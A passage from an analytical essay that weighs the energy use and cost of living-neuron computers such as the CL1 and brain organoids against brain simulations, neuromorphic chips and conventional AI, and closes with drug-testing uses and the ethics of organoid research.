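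Cortical Labs has argued since at least 2020 that computing with living neurons could save energy. *A startup is building computer chips using human neurons* (Kahn, 2020) reported that the company hoped to do AI's tasks with a fraction of the power. Its sales page says, "What digital AI models spend tremendous resources trying to emulate, we begin with." NUS Medicine (2026) likewise presents the Singapore rack as a way to expand AI with much less power, although Stan points out that the announcement contained no energy figures.

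Smirnova, Caffo and colleagues (2023), who want to compute with organoids, give the fullest version of the argument that living neurons use less energy. In *Organoid intelligence (OI)*, they compare the human brain with Frontier, an American supercomputer that performed 1.1 × 10^18 operations per second on 21 megawatts. They estimate that a brain does about as much on 20 watts, which makes it a million times more efficient. They add that people learn from fewer examples, needing about ten to tell "same" from "different", while ten million were not enough for a machine in 2018. They conclude that a machine needs 10 billion times as much energy as a person to learn a new task.

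The million-fold figure depends on how many operations per second it takes to match a brain. If 10^15 are enough, as Carlsmith thinks more likely than not, a machine as efficient as Frontier would need about 19 kilowatts, and the gap would shrink to roughly a thousand-fold.

Smirnova and colleagues' example of learning is also less one-sided than it looks. Training AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, took about 4 × 10^10 joules, which they equate with an active adult's metabolism over ten years. A professional Go player also trains for about ten years, so by this measure the two used similar amounts of energy. Unlike the player, the trained program could then be copied.

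All these figures describe human brains, and organoids have yet to show anything like a brain's abilities. Smirnova and colleagues acknowledge that computing with organoids would have very different power demands, because cell culture uses so much energy. Reports on biocomputing tend to omit this caveat. Agarwal (2025) reports in *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* that biocomputing could cut AI's energy use by "1 million to 10 billion times". These are the same two ratios, applied to a technology whose energy use nobody had measured.

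### Energy per neuron

The comparison below is arithmetic from published power figures and neuron counts. It does not compare machines doing the same job.

A CL1 draws about 25 watts and holds up to 800,000 neurons. At full capacity it uses about 31 microwatts per neuron, roughly 130,000 times the brain's 0.23 nanowatts. With only 200,000 neurons, as in the Doom demonstration, it uses four times as much power per neuron. ChannelLife reports 850 to 1,000 watts for a rack of 30 units, or 28 to 33 watts each, so the 25-watt figure seems about right.

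The Fugaku supercomputer draws about 30 megawatts at full load. The mouse cortex simulation used 92 per cent of Fugaku's nodes and took 32 seconds to compute each second of activity in 9 million neurons, so it used about 100 joules per neuron per simulated second.

In the standard cortex model, which uses point neurons, each neuron receives roughly 13,000 synaptic events per second. A graphics chip that uses 74 nanojoules per event therefore needs about a thousandth of a joule to simulate one neuron for one second of its activity.

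| System | How it represents neurons | Joules per neuron per second of activity | Relative to the CL1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | living cells | 2.3 × 10^−10 | 1/130,000 |
| TrueNorth chip | point neurons, 256 synapses each | 7 × 10^−8 | 1/450 |
| Hala Point at full power | point neurons, 110 synapses each | 2.3 × 10^−6 | 1/14 |
| CL1 | living cells | 3.1 × 10^−5 | 1 |
| Four Graphcore chips | point neurons, 3,900 synapses each | 1.7 × 10^−4 | 5 |
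| One graphics chip | point neurons, 3,900 synapses each | 9 × 10^−4 | 30 |
| Fugaku | hundreds of compartments per neuron | 100 | 3 million |

Which is cheaper depends on how detailed the simulation is. Living neurons are far cheaper than a simulation with ion channels and branches, and would still be cheaper if the computer were a thousand times more efficient than Fugaku. Simulating point neurons with few synapses, on chips designed for them, is cheaper than using the CL1. But the CL1 is modestly cheaper than simulating point neurons with a realistic number of synapses.

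*Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* puts an analogue neuromorphic chip at about 10,000 times the brain's energy use, close to the ratio for Hala Point. It predicts that modern manufacturing would improve the analogue design about 50-fold. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* argues for living tissue because chips scaled up towards the complexity of the cortex would need kilowatts to megawatts. But keeping 86 billion living neurons in CL1s would take 107,500 units and 2.7 megawatts, more than the 2 megawatts needed to run enough Hala Points to reach 10^14 synapses.

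### Where a hybrid's power goes

In *To brain or not to brain organoids*, Magliaro and Ahluwalia (2023) worked out an organoid's energy budget differently. They used figures from cultured meat production, which needs similar incubators, pumps and nutrients.

1. Growing a kilogram of meat for 30 days takes about 200 megajoules, an average of 77 watts.
2. An organoid weighs about 0.4 milligrams, so its share is 30 millionths of a watt. That is only five times what the same weight of brain uses.
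3. Recording from the organoid with a dense electrode array takes more than 0.3 watts, roughly 10,000 times as much as growing it.
4. The total is about a megawatt per kilogram.

For a brain's weight of organoids, this comes to 1.4 megawatts, within a factor of two of the CL1 estimate. That is less than Frontier's 21 megawatts but about 70,000 times what a brain uses. The estimate leaves out the computers that interpret the recordings and the energy used to grow and train replacements. Magliaro and Ahluwalia recommend instead making better computers, modelled on the brain and run on sustainable energy.

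A CL1 uses 25 watts, almost none of which goes to the cells themselves. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* repeats a claim that the CL1 uses less energy than a calculator, which may be true of the cells but is not true of the whole machine.

This also means hybrids have room to improve, because a box with more neurons would probably not need proportionally more power. One with 11 million neurons at the same 25 watts would match Hala Point. The 2025 Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) reports that organoids can now contain one to two million neurons, so six to eleven would be enough. However, an organoid can't grow beyond a few millimetres without blood vessels, because oxygen doesn't reach the middle. The extra neurons would also be little use without more electrodes, and electrodes account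 for most of the power in Magliaro and Ahluwalia's budget.

### Price per neuron

A CL1 costs $35,000, or $20,000 each when bought in a rack of 30, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*. That is 4.4 cents per neuron, or 2.5 cents in the rack. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, one unit's electricity costs about $22 a year.

An H100 graphics chip costs about $30,000 and draws 700 watts. Schons estimates that 20,000 modern graphics chips could run a human brain made of the simplest neuron models, or 4.3 million neurons per chip. At that rate, the chip costs 0.7 cents per simulated neuron. The CL1 saves about a hundredth of a cent of electricity per neuron per year, so even at the CL1's lower price, it would take more than 150 years to make up the difference in purchase price. Schons's estimate may be optimistic. If a chip could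 run only a tenth as many neurons, it would cost more per neuron than a CL1, but electricity would still be a small part of the total cost of either.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI in general. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If the equipment lasts five years, operating expenses are about a tenth of the total. Electricity is only part of those expenses, so even free electricity would save less than that. Power matters more where the grid has no spare capacity, because a data centre that can't get a connection can't open.

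Neuron cultures last up to six months, so each CL1 needs at least two batches a year. Live in the Future's *Singapore's Biological Data Center Has 16 Million Living Neurons* gives a rough estimate of $1,000 per batch, and $5,000 to $10,000 a year per unit including nutrients and technicians. These are extrapolations, not company figures. If they're roughly right, caring for the cells costs hundreds of times as much as powering the unit.

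For detailed neurons, the living culture is still much cheaper. Simulating 800,000 of them at Fugaku's efficiency would use 22 kilowatt-hours for each second of simulated activity. The electricity would cost about $8,000 per simulated hour, or $35 million for six months, compared with $35,000 for a CL1. This is the strongest case for the hybrid argument, and it applies to anyone who needs the ion channels and branches of hundreds of thousands of neurons over a long period.

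Employing a person is a far cheaper way to get the abilities of a whole human brain than either technology, and a person's brain is already trained and connected to a body. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one emulated human brain would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100s and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Renting 107,500 CL1s at $300 a week each would cost about $190,000 an hour, and they would hold separate cultures with no brain-like organisation.

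### The price of a wiring diagram

Simulating a particular brain has a large fixed cost, because someone has to map it first. According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 what it would take to map a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and require 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 for each of 70 million neurons. The whole project could take 17 years.

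Most of that money would pay people to correct a computer's mistakes. Tracing programs sometimes split one neuron into fragments or merge two neurons into one, and a person may need 40 hours to correct a single mouse neuron. PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, reduces this work about 80-fold, which would cut the Wellcome estimate for checking to between $90 million and $260 million. Another technique gives each neuron its own combination of coloured protein labels, so that fragments of the same cell are easier to match. A third swells the tissue about twentyfold in each direction, so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses. Schons thinks these advances together could make it possible to map a mouse brain in five years for $100 million, or $1.40 per neuron.

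The falling cost of mapping neurons supports some optimism. Zanichelli and colleagues put it at $16,500 per neuron for the first worm and about $100 for recent zebrafish. But Schons extrapolates that the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, and later ones tens of billions.

Neurons cost only a few cents each to grow, but that price isn't comparable to the cost of mapping a brain, because neurons in a culture connect more or less at random. A simulation with random wiring doesn't need a map either, since a program can generate the connections, as in the largest human-scale models. A map is necessary only for reproducing the wiring of a real brain, and no culture on sale has that wiring.

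A map also has to be made only once, while each new user of living neurons has to grow another culture. The fruit fly's wiring diagram already exists and is free to reuse, and Schons estimates that consumer gaming hardware can run simple models of all the fly's neurons.

### Copies and mortal computers

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy in which emulated people can be copied. Someone scans and trains one excellent worker, then copies the result to meet demand. The copies compete for jobs, so wages fall towards the cost of running the hardware. A copy can also be paused or run faster, at a cost that rises roughly with its speed.

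Spread over a million copies, a $100 billion scan costs $100,000 per copy. Copying doesn't reduce the cost of running each one, however. An emulated worker would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and that would have to fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands to compete with an ordinary salary. Hanson's economic argument is therefore a good reason to prefer software to tissue, but brain emulation would still be unaffordable at these running costs.

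Engineers go to great trouble to make digital chips behave identically, so that a program works the same on all of them. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving this up. Each device could use cheap, low-power analogue parts and learn to work with its own irregularities. The connection strengths it learned would be useless in any other device, so its knowledge would be lost when the device failed. Hinton called this "mortal computation" and thought it might be the only way to run a network with a trillion connections on a few watts.

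Hinton was writing mainly about hardware, but a living culture is a mortal computer too, because what it learns is lost when its cells die. It doesn't yet save energy as mortal computers are meant to, because the box around it uses far more power than the cells do.

Having to train each living culture separately adds considerable cost. Suppose a company wants 1,000 controllers for identical robots. With software, it trains one and copies it. With cultures that live for six months, it has to train 2,000 a year, and Magliaro and Ahluwalia warn that organoids vary so much between batches that the same training may not give the same result. Hinton suggests passing knowledge between mortal devices by having a new one learn from an old one's answers, but this takes time for every copy.

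Living neurons may also die before they can be fully trained. Thomas Hartung, one of the founders of organoid intelligence, told Spichak that a biological system that learns might need several years of training. Laboratories have kept some organoids alive for nearly two years, but a CL1's cells last six months at most. No one yet has a reliable way to train living networks, either. *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing* (Jordan, Kutter and colleagues, 2024) explains that a programmer can change the numbers in an artificial network directly, whereas living networks need entirely new methods.

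An experimenter can also save a simulated brain, change one synapse, run it again and compare the results, whereas nobody can return a living culture to an earlier state. Simulations can also save time. The model of a patch of cortex on Graphcore chips ran 22.7 times faster than real time, so it could cover a month of activity in about 32 hours.

### The competitor that simulates no brain

Most buyers want a task done and don't care whether neurons do it. This is the biggest problem for the argument because it applies to both brain simulations and hybrids.

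Balancing a pole, the task in the best-controlled organoid experiment, is a standard exercise for engineering students. A basic controller multiplies four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed) by four weights and adds the results. Even 1,000 updates per second take fewer than 10,000 operations, which a cheap microcontroller can do on a few thousandths of a watt. A comparison of watts per neuron would leave out this option because the controller has no neurons.

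Harder tasks are getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the price of using a language model with a given test score may be falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the score. It also cites an estimate that the cost is falling 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems but only 3.23-fold for a harder set.

If costs fall 10-fold a year, a 100,000-fold reduction takes five years, and even at 3.23-fold a year it takes only about ten. Energy use won't follow cost exactly, but this is a problem for FinalSpark's goal of using 100,000 times less energy, because a hybrid has to beat the AI on sale when it is ready, not the AI that was on sale when its developers started work. The fall in costs may slow, and the newest models remain expensive because their developers keep making them more capable.

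Comparisons based on training energy also need to account for the fact that a trained model can be copied for many users. Agarwal compares the roughly 1,300 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, an earlier language model, with the modest needs of a brain. A brain would take about 7,400 years to use that much energy. Divided among a million users, the training energy is 1.3 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in less than three days. Each user's requests take additional energy.

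Grace (2015) shows how much the price of a "brain" depends on what it has to do. Using Moravec's estimate of the computation needed to match the brain's performance, Grace calculated a running cost of about $3 an hour. The estimate for an emulation is at least several thousand times higher, even with newer chips, because an emulation has to follow the brain's own steps. Grace remarked that if $3 were right and hardware were all that mattered, the robot revolution would already have started. The software was missing, and developers have since written much of it without copying a brain.

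One argument for hybrids is that neurons learn from less data. Hon Weng Chong, who runs Cortical Labs, tells NUS Medicine that biological computing is meant to supplement AI where data is sparse, and suggests using it in robotics, cybersecurity and fraud detection. The Pong cultures learned faster than reinforcement learning programs that had equally little practice. But they started afresh each session, and a fraud detector needs to retain what it learns. Language models can also learn many new tasks from a few examples in their prompts, which the machines in Smirnova and colleagues' comparison could not do.

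### Where living neurons are still worth buying

Living neurons have the strongest case over simulation in drug testing, because the customer wants to know how living cells respond. A simulation can predict a drug's effect only if its programmers already know how the drug acts on the parts they have modelled. Brett Kagan of Cortical Labs told Scientific American that 93 to 99 per cent of clinical trials in neuropsychiatry fail, depending on how one counts. Kagan adds that neurons respond differently to drugs when they are in a game than when they receive no input, which is a reason to connect them to electronics. Live in the Future reports that a CL1 culture showed epilepsy-like activity in one test, and that epilepsy drugs restored its ability to learn. The same article puts the cost of a late-stage trial at $50 million to $300 million. Avoiding one failed $50 million trial would pay for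 about 1,400 CL1s.

Some of this work doesn't need a hybrid, because the organoids don't have to compute anything. Michigan Public's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) describes how Guo-li Ming's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania grows organoids from patients' brain tumours to find out which drug works on each tumour.

Living neurons also remain useful, in principle, for brain repair, because a graft has to form synapses with the patient's own cells, which no program can do. Its competitors are drugs, electrodes and transplants without electronics, so cheaper AI would not replace it. Cheaper AI may even help, since better software can decode the graft's signals. The commercial case depends on whether the grafts work in people, and researchers have so far reported tests of grafts combined with electronics only in animals.

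The case for using living neurons as low-power controllers is much weaker. Smirnova and colleagues point out that a young zebrafish hunts and escapes predators on 0.1 microwatts, which no chip can match. But the fish supplies its own oxygen, food and protection from infection. A robot would have to carry equipment to provide all of these to human cells and keep them at 37 degrees. A 100 watt-hour battery would run a CL1 for four hours and a TrueNorth chip for about two months. Living controllers would become attractive only if engineers cut the power used for life support to a small fraction of a watt and the cells kept what they learned.

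### Ethics as a cost

Using human tissue carries obligations that using a graphics chip doesn't. Cortical Labs reportedly wants customers to get ethical approval before using a CL1. Donors have to consent to how their cells are used, and someone who gave skin for medical research may not have expected it to be used in a commercial data centre.

These costs are modest for now, partly because few rules apply. Stanford bioethicist Henry Greely notes in The Scientist's *Human Neural Organoid Research Needs Better Regulation* (2025) that review boards protect human subjects and committees protect laboratory animals, but organoids are neither. The main international stem cell guidelines have had three substantial revisions in 18 years.

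Stricter rules would probably depend on size and complexity. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference proposed requiring an ethical review when organoids reach certain combinations of size, complexity and function. Smirnova has suggested limits on how long organoids may live and which experiments they may undergo. Such limits would affect the economics more than any fee, because a hybrid becomes efficient by putting more neurons in each box and keeping them alive for longer, and these changes are the most likely to bring restrictions.

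Current organoids are unlikely to feel anything. They lack the connections between the thalamus and the cortex that many neuroscientists consider essential for consciousness in mammals, and outside a body they have no senses. Hartung and Ming both think it is too early to worry about this. But some organoids have more neurons than a honeybee, an animal that many researchers now regard as possibly sentient. In Stanford Law School's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Greely calculates that 20 connected organoids could be about the size of a mouse brain, and mice almost certainly feel pain.

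A company can't avoid the question by keeping its neuron cultures simple, because simple cultures do little that a cheap chip cannot. A hybrid closer to a working brain might be more useful, but there are also stronger reasons to restrict it. An investor therefore has to allow for the chance that expanding a successful product becomes illegal.

Whether simulation would avoid these ethical concerns depends on which theory of consciousness is correct. If Chalmers is right, a sufficiently faithful emulation would have experiences too, and deleting a copy could matter as much as letting a neuron culture die. If Tononi and Koch are right, a simulation on ordinary hardware would feel essentially nothing, which would give software an ethical advantage over living tissue. On either view, there is little cause for concern about a point-neuron model of a small patch of cortex or the four-weight controller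 that balances a pole.
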